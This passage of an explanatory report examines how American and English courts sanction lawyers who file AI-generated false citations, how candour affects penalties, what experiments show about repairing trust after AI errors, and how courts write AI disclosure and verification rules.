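Comparing the two cases can mislead, because a trial judge controls who appears in one case, while a disciplinary judge controls the lawyer's licence. Colorado's treatment of Crabill is better evidence of the effect of candour, because the same standards point to different penalties for his carelessness and his lie. The fines are weaker evidence, since those in Wyoming and in *Lnu* both came to $5,000.

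An early admission does not help much if the correction is poor. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January 2026 the defendants reported false quotations in a brief signed by Richard Rollo. Within a day, he admitted that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In his first letter to the court he also blamed an oversight in a paralegal's check. He later accepted full responsibility and had to pay $2,500 himself.

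According to Brinsa, a federal prosecutor told a court in writing that errors in a pleading came from a draft he had filed by mistake, when they had come from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. The driverless-car company Cruise also got into trouble for giving its regulator an incomplete account.

Accepting blame can help even a lawyer who had little to do with the error. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case in Delaware in which three lawyers broke the conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine him. His small role may explain the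 result as well as his acceptance of blame does.

### Feldman's review of 100 cases

A larger sample can show whether these cases are typical. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, August 2026) reviews 100 recent American cases involving lawyers, drawn from Charlotin's database. Feldman then kept only the cases with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough detail to judge how the lawyer behaved after learning of the error. Only the summary of his review is public, and it gives no figures.

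Feldman reports that nearly every error of high importance to the case led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, shifted blame, repeated the misconduct or introduced new inaccuracies after receiving notice. They were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error.

If nearly all the most important errors led to serious consequences for the lawyers, candour can have done little to prevent those consequences, though it may have affected how harsh they were. An admission could probably spare a lawyer only in less damaging cases.

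Feldman's findings are correlations, and they may overstate how much it helps to admit an error. Lawyers who admit errors quickly may be more careful and so make smaller ones. Judges also choose how much of a lawyer's behaviour to describe, and one who plans a heavy penalty has good reason to describe every evasion. But the findings could instead understate the benefit. Charlotin's database omits errors that lawyers quietly corrected, so Feldman's sample may leave out the best results of admitting a mistake.

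### Experiments on repairing trust

Researchers can vary the explanation in a controlled experiment while keeping the error the same, but most of this work studies apologies from machines. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people used a customer service chatbot for a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood the customer or failed to understand at all. It then apologised, explained its response, offered alternatives or asked the customer questions. People trusted the chatbot more after an apology, an explanation or an offer of alternatives than after no repair, but asking questions did not increase trust. Repairs the chatbot made by itself worked better than those that needed the user's help.

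*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, compared mistakes with deliberate decisions. In a simulated military mission, participants followed a virtual human or robot partner that warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in the model by Mayer and colleagues. The explanation restored all three ratings when the partner described a mistake, but only the ability rating when it described a choice. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

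The effect of an error also depends on when it happens and how serious it is. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to work with an image classifier as if they were military operators or social media moderators. Each person saw 14 images. In most groups, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. The mistake was either serious or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point. The remaining groups saw no mistakes.

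Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military setting, a serious final error cut trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. The differences in the social media setting were not statistically significant. The classifier never apologised, but when it got the first image wrong and the rest right, some participants wrote that they had regained confidence.

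In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant. Trust was significantly higher when the assistant acknowledged its mistakes than when it did nothing about them, and earlier repair tended to work better.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and had them choose between two apologies. Some apologies were a bare "I'm sorry", some explained the cause, and some expressed sympathy, but all came with the same correction. People generally preferred the explanations, though they favoured sympathy after a gender-biased answer. When the chatbot had invented a citation, which is the error courts see most often, people took it seriously but showed no clear preference.

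An apology can be better than silence and still be worse than an explanation, so these results need not conflict. Konopka and Wiesche compared an apology with no repair and found that the apology raised trust. They detected no overall difference between human-like repairs, such as apologising, and system-like ones, such as explaining. Ashktorab and colleagues compared apologies with each other and found that people generally preferred other apologies to a bare one. They also cite earlier research in which people thought a robot more capable if it apologised and offered a plan to fix the problem than if it only apologised.

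Other conflicts are harder to resolve because the studies used such different tasks, machines and measures. Kox and colleagues cite studies in which denial worked better after a breach of integrity and apology worked better after a failure of ability, and another that found the opposite. Ashktorab and colleagues cite one study in which accepting fault preserved trust better than shifting blame, and another in which machine-like agents did better by blaming their surroundings. Freel and colleagues found that late errors did the most damage, but they cite an earlier experiment in which severe errors at the start did more. They also cite a study in which explanations hardly helped after a social robot's high-stakes mistake, whereas an explanation restored every rating in Kox and colleagues' simulated mission.

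### Whether the experiments apply to institutions

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. Those in the image classifier study spent about 14 minutes on it, earned $12 an hour and suffered no harm if the classifier was wrong. A judge who accepts a false citation may decide a case wrongly, and other courts may repeat the mistake.

Participants also had no practical way to check an explanation, which could make a denial or a convenient excuse look more effective than it would be in court. The Ninth Circuit judges read *Udo* and *Lai* and saw that typing mistakes could not explain either citation. Participants in these experiments never learned later that an explanation was false, whereas that kind of discovery caused most of the damage in *Lnu* and to Crabill.

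The timing of an error probably also matters differently in court than in an experiment. A person who rates a classifier after 14 images may give the last one extra weight. A court keeps records, and the judges in *Lnu* searched Sethi's other briefs, so later good work does not erase an early error. Courts can also require sworn statements or outside checks, which lets a lawyer they don't much trust continue. They also penalise people partly to deter others, and Rankin fined the Wyoming lawyers despite believing them.

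Some of the experimental findings probably apply to real cases. In the experiments that measured trust, acknowledging an error usually worked better than doing nothing, which fits Feldman's review. The difference between mistakes and choices also resembles Colorado's distinction between negligence and knowing misconduct, so courts may forgive a lawyer's poor checking more easily than a decision to mislead them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the partner in the simulated mission made a defensible choice and Crabill told a lie.

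In a closer test, judges or disciplinary officials would read case files that differed only in the lawyer's explanation, then set a penalty and conditions. Until someone runs one, the court cases are better evidence of how an institution will react than the experiments are.

### What to do after an error

The cases support the following sequence for the person responsible. An institution can use the same list to judge the response it receives.

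1. Stop anyone from relying on the document. Withdraw it, or ask the court to disregard it, before looking for replacements. Crabill had about an hour before his hearing and spent at least part of it searching for real cases. If an opponent or colleague raises a doubt, check that day, since the Wyoming lawyers lost a week by missing Walmart's warning.

2. Notify the institution and everyone else affected, even if the cause is still unclear. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell learned from its opponents, Boies Schiller Flexner, that an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case contained AI errors. Carrier Management (2026) reports that a senior partner phoned the opposing firm on a Friday to thank it and apologise. He wrote to the judge the next day. A junior lawyer should also tell a supervisor at once, which Crabill did not do.

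3. Name the source of the error. Say which tool produced it, who used it, what they asked it to do and which checks they skipped. If any of this is uncertain, say so, and do not guess at an innocent cause. A person who signed the document should not offer a subordinate's mistake as an excuse. Institutions should insist on the name of the tool even when they do not need it to fix a penalty, because court decisions seldom record it.

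4. Correct every affected document. List each error, then open each source and confirm that it supports the claim. If no real source does, drop the claim, as Rollo should have done when he removed only the quotation marks. Then check other work by the same person or with the same tool. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm attached a schedule of its errors and reviewed all its other filings in the matter. Sethi's other briefs contained five more invented citations, which the judges had to find for themselves.

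5. Show what has changed, with evidence. Morgan & Morgan gave the court proof of its training and its new software notice, and Rankin decided not to pursue the firm because he would probably have ordered similar measures himself. A written policy proves less. Sethi and Rounds relied on a ban on AI that they never produced in writing, and the judges called it irrelevant. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training before he filed the brief. An institution can ask for a sample of later filings, together with a record of who read each source, to find out whether anyone follows the new process.

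## Choosing a sanction and judging whether it deters

Once a court has established who filed false material and how that person explained it, the court has to choose a penalty. American judges can use several legal powers, and the penalties available depend on which one they use.

### Legal powers in the United States

Federal trial judges mostly sanction lawyers under Rule 11, which requires a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing a filing. They compare that inquiry with what a reasonable lawyer would have done at the time of signing, so good faith is no excuse.

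In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, a lawyer and the city disputed fees, and both sides cited invented cases. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI and checked nothing, and the filings carried the signature of a local lawyer who had not reviewed them. Judge Sharion Aycock penalised all four lawyers, because a lawyer who signs a filing cannot hand the duty to check it to software or a colleague.

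Courts differ on how much fault Rule 11 requires when a judge acts without a request from the other side. In Mata, Castel held that he needed to find bad faith. Aycock also acted on her own initiative, but she fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each after finding them only careless.

Every court also has an inherent power to protect its own proceedings, even where no written rule applies. Judges usually have to find bad faith before using it. Aycock used both this power and Rule 11 against the two lawyers who had relied on AI.

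Rule 11 does not cover appeals, so appeal courts rely on other rules. Rule 46(c) of the appellate rules allows them to discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit used it, together with its inherent power, to fine a lawyer $2,500. Rule 38 makes people who bring frivolous appeals pay the other side's fees and costs. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit held that the way lawyers argue an appeal can make it frivolous, even if better arguments existed. Rule 38 does not permit fines, so the court used its inherent power to add $30,000 in fines.

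A court can also refer the lawyer to the state bar for action against the licence.

All these powers apply mainly to the person who signed, but a lawyer who did not sign can also be penalized. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the local lawyer, Timothy Murphy, had left the briefs entirely to a Californian colleague. The judge made him pay about $14,000 under a local rule because, as Law360's *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky et al* reports, he had "failed to meaningfully participate in the case".

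### From a warning to dismissal

In the mildest outcome, the judge accepts the lawyer's explanation or only criticises the lawyer. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes another federal case in Oregon, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, in which a law firm promptly admitted to two invented citations and took corrective steps that satisfied the court.

Heather Hersh, the lawyer in Fletcher, had received a warning in an earlier case. In June 2025 a magistrate judge in Texas found that she had acted recklessly, but he imposed no fine and wrote that he trusted she had learned the importance of diligence and candour. About three months later she filed the brief that led to her fine. The Fifth Circuit judges did not say whether AI was involved in the earlier case.

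Hersh's brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She first told the judges that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". They searched the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. She did not admit using AI until they asked her directly, and then said it had only helped her organise her arguments. The judges did not believe her, and said she would probably have received a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

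Paying the other side's costs compensates the people who had to deal with the error. In *Williams v. Honl USA* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered a party's lawyers to pay the $8,044.25 their opponent had spent responding to a brief with fabricated authority and to the court's questions about it. The court added no fine because it thought the conduct was unlikely to recur.

In Whiting, the judges imposed both kinds of payment. The lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, had filed more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements across three appeals about a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. The judges ordered them to say who wrote the briefs and whether AI had helped, but they answered that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Each had to pay $15,000, and together they had to cover the other side's legal fees and double its costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep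 Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges never expressly found that AI had produced the citations.

Courts that order training usually impose a fine as well. Aycock ordered Kathleen Wilson, one of the out-of-state lawyers in Withers, to take a course on AI and legal ethics within 60 days, because she was the only AI user in the case who had not attended one. The other, Kathryn Williams, had attended several in 2025. She also broke her firm's written policy, which required lawyers to verify the output of its research software.

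Aycock then removed all four lawyers from the case and barred Wilson and Williams from her district for two years. This left both clients without a lawyer, and they had 60 days to find a new one.

A state suspension bars a lawyer from practising anywhere in that state, as happened to Crabill in Colorado after he misled a judge.

The most severe penalty for a client is dismissal of the case. In Couvrette, a woman sued her brothers for $12 million over control of the family winery. Her lawyers' briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight fabricated quotations, for which the judge later imposed fines. After the brothers' lawyers objected, her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed new versions that removed the false citations but kept the same statements of law. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup". In December 2025, he struck out the briefs and permanently dismissed her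 claims.

He also fined Brigandi $15,500, and in March 2026 he divided $94,704.38 of the brothers' legal fees between Brigandi and Murphy. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes the total, about $110,000, as a fine on one lawyer, but most of it was legal fees divided between the two lawyers.

| Case | Money | Other consequences |
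|---|---|---|
| Mata, June 2023 | $5,000 shared by two lawyers and their firm | Letters to the client and to judges falsely named as authors |
| Walmart case in Wyoming, February 2025 | Fines of $3,000, $1,000 and $1,000 | One lawyer removed |
| Couvrette, December 2025 and March 2026 | $15,500 fine and $94,704.38 in fees | Claims dismissed permanently |
| Fletcher, February 2026 | $2,500 fine | None |
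| Whiting, March 2026 | Fines of $15,000 each, plus fees and double costs | Referral to the court's chief judge |
| Lnu, June 2026 | Fines of $2,500 each | Six-month suspension from the court |
| Withers, June 2026 | Fines of $1,000 to $3,500 each | All four lawyers removed and referred to their state bars |

In cases that reach the legal press, fines are typically $1,000 to $5,000 per lawyer. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports a $3,000 penalty for a lawyer whose "corrected" filing kept some of the original false citations. According to OPB, the lawyers for the chief executive of the bedding company MyPillow also paid $3,000 each. Cases that attract no attention may end in lighter penalties.

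Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* lists the penalty in *Couvrette* as the largest American one in Charlotin's database as of October 2026, followed by $85,567.75 in a Florida case, *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*. Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026) puts the *Whiting* total at over $100,000. The largest totals consist mostly of the other side's legal fees, so they depend heavily on what the opponent's lawyers charged and are a poor measure of how serious the error was.

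### What courts weigh

In December 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) set fines of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. Three months later it applied the scale to a brief with 15 invented cases and at least nine invented quotations, which came to $16,500. The judges reduced this to $10,000 after considering the lawyer's detailed explanation and his firm's new procedures. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* adds that he had long-standing health problems.

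A fixed fine treats similar lawyers alike, but a lawyer may decide that it is worth paying. In Couvrette, Clarke adopted the Oregon fines and, for this reason, added the brothers' fees, observing that "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living."

Repetition counts heavily against a lawyer. Irion and Egli were appealing earlier penalties when they filed their false briefs, and both had previously faced discipline for a lack of candour. In Withers, Aycock treated errors in more than one filing as a pattern. She also refused to credit Williams for making arguments that real cases might support, since that was luck.

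Courts also sanction lawyers who fail to supervise, but these lawyers generally pay less than those who use the tool. Aycock fined the two local lawyers, who had both reported themselves to the state bar, less than the drafters and did not bar them from her court. Murphy paid 15% of the fee award in Couvrette.

Harm to the client can increase the lawyer's penalty, but removing the lawyer or dismissing the case can also hurt a client who did nothing wrong. The judges in Whiting did not punish the client because they had no evidence that he had taken part. Clarke had unrebutted evidence that Couvrette herself had probably used AI to draft the briefs. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes his finding that the silence of both Couvrette and Brigandi "speaks volumes". Even so, he could not fine her, because Rule 11 bars courts from fining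 clients for their lawyers' bad legal arguments.

People without lawyers sign their own filings, so this protection does not cover them. Judges may take their lack of legal training into account. These litigants have no licence to lose, so the remaining sanctions are costs, fines and dismissal. In Mississippi, a man representing himself against Amazon had to pay what the company spent answering his fabricated citations.

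None of these courts penalised opposing lawyers for failing to notice false citations. Rule 11 gives little basis for doing so, since lawyers vouch only for the filings they sign. In Withers, Aycock herself found the invented cases on both sides. In Whiting, a footnote in the city's brief prompted the judges to investigate, and in Couvrette the brothers' lawyers identified the first two fakes. Fee awards reward this kind of checking. A court could strengthen the incentive by refusing some fees to a side that had the false brief for months and missed the fakes.

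### Why a reputable legal tool is no defence

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, challenged a drug offender's prison sentence. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file of his main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform.

Howe said that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to produce a first draft, and that he himself had then worked on it for six hours. He said it was his first time using the program this way. All the authorities in the brief were real, but three quotations appeared nowhere in their sources. The brief also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld that sentence.

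The judges held that tools from trusted suppliers still require checking, and cited Magesh and colleagues' tests of legal research products. A reputable brand may even make a user less careful.

Howe answered promptly, took full responsibility and had no disciplinary record in 40 years. The judges imposed no fine, but they removed him, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client, who could not afford a lawyer, had to wait while a replacement wrote new briefs.

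A specialist tool can also be unsuitable for a particular case. Williams told Aycock that her firm's research software covered the states where the firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. Williams later said that it did cover the region. Aycock found that Williams had known about the limitation and used the software anyway.

### England

The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two English cases in which lawyers had given a court false citations. The judges listed their powers as public criticism, costs orders, striking out a case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The list does not include an ordinary fine like the one in *Fletcher*.

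In England, lawyers who file false citations are normally referred to the regulator. The judges said referral was likely to be appropriate in every such case, and that criticism alone would be enough only in exceptional circumstances. The Fifth Circuit is more lenient, and has accepted that criticism may be enough for a first, unintentional offence if the lawyer has apologised.

Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires proof that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the judges decided not to start contempt proceedings against the two lawyers. An earlier hearing in Ayinde had led to regulatory referrals and an order to pay wasted costs. According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025),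 the judge at that hearing particularly criticised the solicitors for calling five invented cases "minor citation errors".

The High Court also said it would ask in future whether heads of chambers and managing partners had made sure their lawyers understood their duties. American judges in Withers and Farris asked about firm policies and supervision but penalised only individuals.

### Whether penalties deter

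The Sixth Circuit set the fines in Whiting at $15,000 partly because smaller ones had "plainly been inadequate", citing the continuing stream of cases as evidence. A month earlier, the Fifth Circuit had said the problem was getting worse.

Neither court knew the error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers make. Penalties may have prevented many errors even as the number of cases kept growing. The recent fall in Charlotin's quarterly totals does not show that penalties work either, since better tools may explain it.

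Repeat offenders show that penalties do not stop everyone. Wilson apologised to Aycock at a hearing on January 20, 2026, and in March she filed two documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case. Aycock had not yet punished her, so her case is better evidence about the effect of a hearing than of a fine. Irion had less excuse, because a federal trial court in Tennessee suspended him for five years for lying while he and Egli were still briefing the Whiting appeals. These examples cannot show how often penalties fail, because the records do not show which lawyers learned from a penalty and then checked their work.

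A rough calculation suggests why modest fines might not deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours at $300 an hour, or $900. At the error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing a false one. If someone notices one in five of the briefs with false citations, a lawyer who skips the check gets caught 2.4% of the time. A $2,500 fine then costs the lawyer an average of $60 per unchecked brief, and the fine would have to reach $37,500 to match the cost of checking. If the court noticed every brief with a false citation, a $7,500 fine would be enough.

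A lawyer who is caught stands to lose more than the fine, including clients, time and perhaps a licence. But some lawyers never weigh these risks. Wilson told Aycock that she had not known what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her, but a larger fine would not deter a lawyer who really did not know.

Testing whether penalties deter errors requires comparing error rates between courts that penalise differently, or within one court before and after it changed its penalties. The Sixth Circuit judges cited no such study. Charlotin counts decisions, and Feldman's review examined what leads to a serious penalty, not how penalties affect later filings.

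Researchers could test whether Oregon's price list, which began in December 2025, deters false citations. They would take random samples of briefs from the state's Court of Appeals in the years before and after that date and check every citation, then do the same in a similar state with no price list. Better AI tools should affect both states, so a larger fall in false citations in Oregon would suggest that the prices helped. The federal court in Oregon would make a poor comparison, because Clarke adopted the same prices nine days later.

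A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. A large court could randomly divide lawyers into two groups and warn one group that clerks would check every citation in a sample of its filings, with a stated penalty for fabrications. Clerks would check equal numbers of filings from both groups. If 2% of unwarned lawyers' filings contained an invented case, the court would need about 2,300 filings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. The trial would measure the combined effect of the warning and the penalty. To isolate the penalty's effect, the court could give a third group the same warning with a higher fine.

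### Harsher penalties, national reporting or prevention

The Sixth Circuit's argument for harsher penalties is partly about compensation. The judges in Whiting had to verify every citation themselves, and the city had to defend three appeals. The judges also said they could no longer rely on anything Irion and Egli wrote, so the lawyers' misconduct would continue to take up the court's time. Those reasons justify making lawyers pay for the harm, even if the penalty doesn't deter other lawyers.

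The case for large fines as a deterrent is weaker. In the Fifth Circuit, judges must choose the least severe penalty that will deter, and nobody has shown which penalty that is. A large fine also does little if the lawyer doesn't pay it. By June 12, 2026, Brigandi had not paid his $15,500, according to Vaquill AI, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. Severe penalties can also discourage people from admitting their errors, unless judges reliably reduce the penalty for those who do.

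National reporting of AI sanctions would address repeat offenses, which individual fines handle badly. Judges currently decide case by case whether to send their orders to state bars and other courts. Aycock sent hers to three state bars and two other courts, but her two-year ban applies only in northern Mississippi. If every court reported its AI sanctions to a shared register, a judge deciding whether to admit an out-of-state lawyer could look up that lawyer's history. The register would also help researchers if it recorded the tool, the type of error and the penalty. But a careless, honest mistake could stay on a lawyer's record for years, so the register would need to separate carelessness from dishonesty and remove minor entries after a set time.

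Prevention stops the error before it harms anyone, including clients like Farris. Neither a policy nor a training course was enough for Williams, so courts should put more weight on checks that leave evidence. In Whiting, Farris and Withers, the judges demanded copies of the cited cases once they suspected a problem. If courts required copies or working links with every brief, most invented cases would be caught before filing. Somebody would still have to read the real cases to catch inaccuracies.

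Until better evidence exists, a court has good reason to make first offenders who are honest about the error pay for the harm and prove that they have changed how they check their filings, and to use its powers over lawyers' licences against those who lie or reoffend. Money spent on pursuing larger fines would probably do more good if it paid clerks to check a random sample of filings, since that raises the chance of detecting errors.

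## Writing disclosure and verification rules

The first judge to write a rule about AI in court filings did so on May 30, 2023, about three weeks before Castel sanctioned the lawyers in Mata. Courts have issued many more since, and they still disagree about whether AI needs separate rules.

A court's main options are to rely on existing duties, require disclosure, require a verification statement, ban AI, or check filings automatically. Many judges combine disclosure with verification.

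### Five kinds of rule

A court that relies on existing duties either adds no new rule or issues only a reminder. In the order *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois groups it with the "terse reminders that all filers need to follow statutes" and the ordinary rules, and calls such reminders "unfortunately necessary".

*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), an article in the law journal Judicature, reproduces several early disclosure rules. In one, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of Chicago told anyone who used generative AI for research or drafting that they "must disclose in the filing that AI was used", name the tool and explain how they used it.

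A verification statement is a signed statement that a person has checked the AI output. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas, who issued the first order, required lawyers and self-represented parties to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human being would check any AI-drafted language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases".

Some judges ban generative AI in court filings. For example, *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, forbids its use "in the preparation of any filing submitted to the Court", with sanctions up to dismissal. The order exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, and from Google and Bing. These services now include generative AI, so the exemption could be read to allow the kind of legal research tool that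 Magesh and colleagues tested.

Bans can also miss the risky step. According to the National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), Judge Sharon Coleman in Chicago prohibits using AI to "draft memoranda". A lawyer could still use AI to find cases, then write the memorandum by hand and cite fake cases it produced. A narrower ban may be easier to enforce if it covers conduct that a judge can see. Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that a judge barred lawyers from using AI to compose answers on the spot in her court after she caught one doing so with a chatbot during a hearing.

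Automatic citation checking is still a proposal. In the version the National Law Review published, lawyers would attach every case they cite, and the electronic filing system would "reject any filing where a citation lacks a case" in the attached folder.

### The first standing orders

Starr issued his order three days after the *New York Times* reported on the invented cases in Mata. Lawyers had to file the certificate when they first appeared in a case, so they were making a promise mostly about documents they had not yet written. Starr also left room for more trust in a tool, since anyone who believed a platform was accurate and reliable enough for legal briefing could ask him for permission to use it and explain why.

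Within ten days, three more judges had issued orders with different requirements. Judge Michael Baylson's order in Pennsylvania covered every kind of AI, including tools that generate no text, and required lawyers to certify that they had verified each citation. Judge Fuentes required lawyers to name the tool they used. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade required them to identify the passages AI had drafted and to certify that they had not exposed anyone's confidential business information. Courts in Manitoba and Yukon followed with disclosure rules before the end of June.

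Fuentes withdrew his order almost a year after issuing it. He told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting that he had found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Little changed for lawyers in his court, because the order had relied on Rule 11 to treat a signature as a promise that the signer had read every cited authority.

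The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring everyone filing a brief to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting it or that a human had reviewed "all generated text, including all citations and legal analysis". The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, published the text of the proposal.

Many lawyers objected that existing rules already covered false information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided not to adopt its proposed AI rule "at this time". Its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence. The notice also reminded lawyers of their duties under appellate Rule 6(b)(1)(B), but that rule deals with bankruptcy appeals and does not mention accuracy. The court made this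 error, an inaccuracy by the definitions in Magesh and colleagues' work, while asking others to check carefully.

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, who teaches law in Toronto, had co-written the Judicature article. Both welcomed the decision and hoped other courts would copy it, according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. The Fifth Circuit later fined Hersh even though it had no special rule.

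### Rules and proposals in late 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit, which hears appeals from Colorado and five neighbouring states, became the first federal appeals court to adopt the kind of rule that the Fifth Circuit had rejected. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that lawyers and self-represented parties will have to certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, if they violate the rule, the judges can strike the document, treat the affected argument as waived, or decide or dismiss the appeal. The judges can also impose fines and order payment of the other side's legal fees. Losing an argument or an appeal this way harms the client, who may have had no part in the error.

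The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had a duty to check their filings but that the court kept seeing AI-generated material that breached that duty, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

The federal trial courts in Nebraska and Hawaii each require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they have verified the output. Hawaii's rule dates from November 2023. *Judicial Orders*, a table kept by the electronic evidence association EDRM, gives the rule's title as "Use of unverified sources".

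State courts have taken different positions. In June 2026 Connecticut's judges began requiring people to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and threatened sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. New York's courts issued a guide in October under which lawyers need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). That month, judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, began requiring disclosure. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) links the order to motions that a prosecutor's office had drafted with AI in a murder case.

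The Illinois Supreme Court advises judges against requiring disclosure of AI use because it considers the professional conduct rules sufficient. This guidance is not binding, and the National Law Review notes that several judges in the state require disclosure anyway. Federal judges in Illinois, such as Fuentes and Coleman, make their own rules.

Florida went furthest in replacing AI-specific rules with a general one. In February, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida (2026), a group of state trial courts, ordered people to disclose generative AI use "on the face of the filing", reasoning that transparency about AI supports accountability, fairness and public confidence. Other Florida circuits had adopted their own versions. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), issued on May 28, called these orders reasonable but said they had created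 a "patchwork". It barred state courts from requiring AI disclosure or certification by any means. Four days later, the Eighteenth Circuit withdrew its rule in *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (Chase, 2026).

Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, which took effect on June 15, anyone who signs a filing now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not AI was involved. The rule lists penalties from a reprimand to dismissal. Signers already had to vouch that there are good grounds for a filing, but only to the best of their knowledge. The new requirement has no such limit, so as worded, a person who checked carefully and still missed a fake citation has broken the rule. Judges may read it more generously. They will also have to decide whether a real case cited for the wrong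 point is "accurately cited".

Florida's order does not apply to federal courts. *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in Orlando, requires every filing to state whether AI helped prepare it. Lawyers in Orlando may therefore have to make a statement in federal court that the state court there cannot require.

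A California bill, SB 574, which the state Senate passed in January 2026, would bar lawyers from filing papers with citations they have not personally read and verified.

| Court or state | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | Verification statement | Adopted, with penalties from the start of 2027 |
| Fifth Circuit | Existing duties only | Dropped its proposed rule in June 2024 |
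| Federal courts in Nebraska and Hawaii | Disclosure and verification statement | In force |
| Florida state courts | Signer vouches for every authority, with no AI disclosure | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| Connecticut state courts | Verification of AI output | Adopted June 2026 |
| New York state courts | Verification without disclosure | Guide, October 2026 |
| Cherokee County, Georgia | Disclosure | Adopted by October 2026 |
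| Illinois state courts | No mandatory disclosure | Non-binding guidance |
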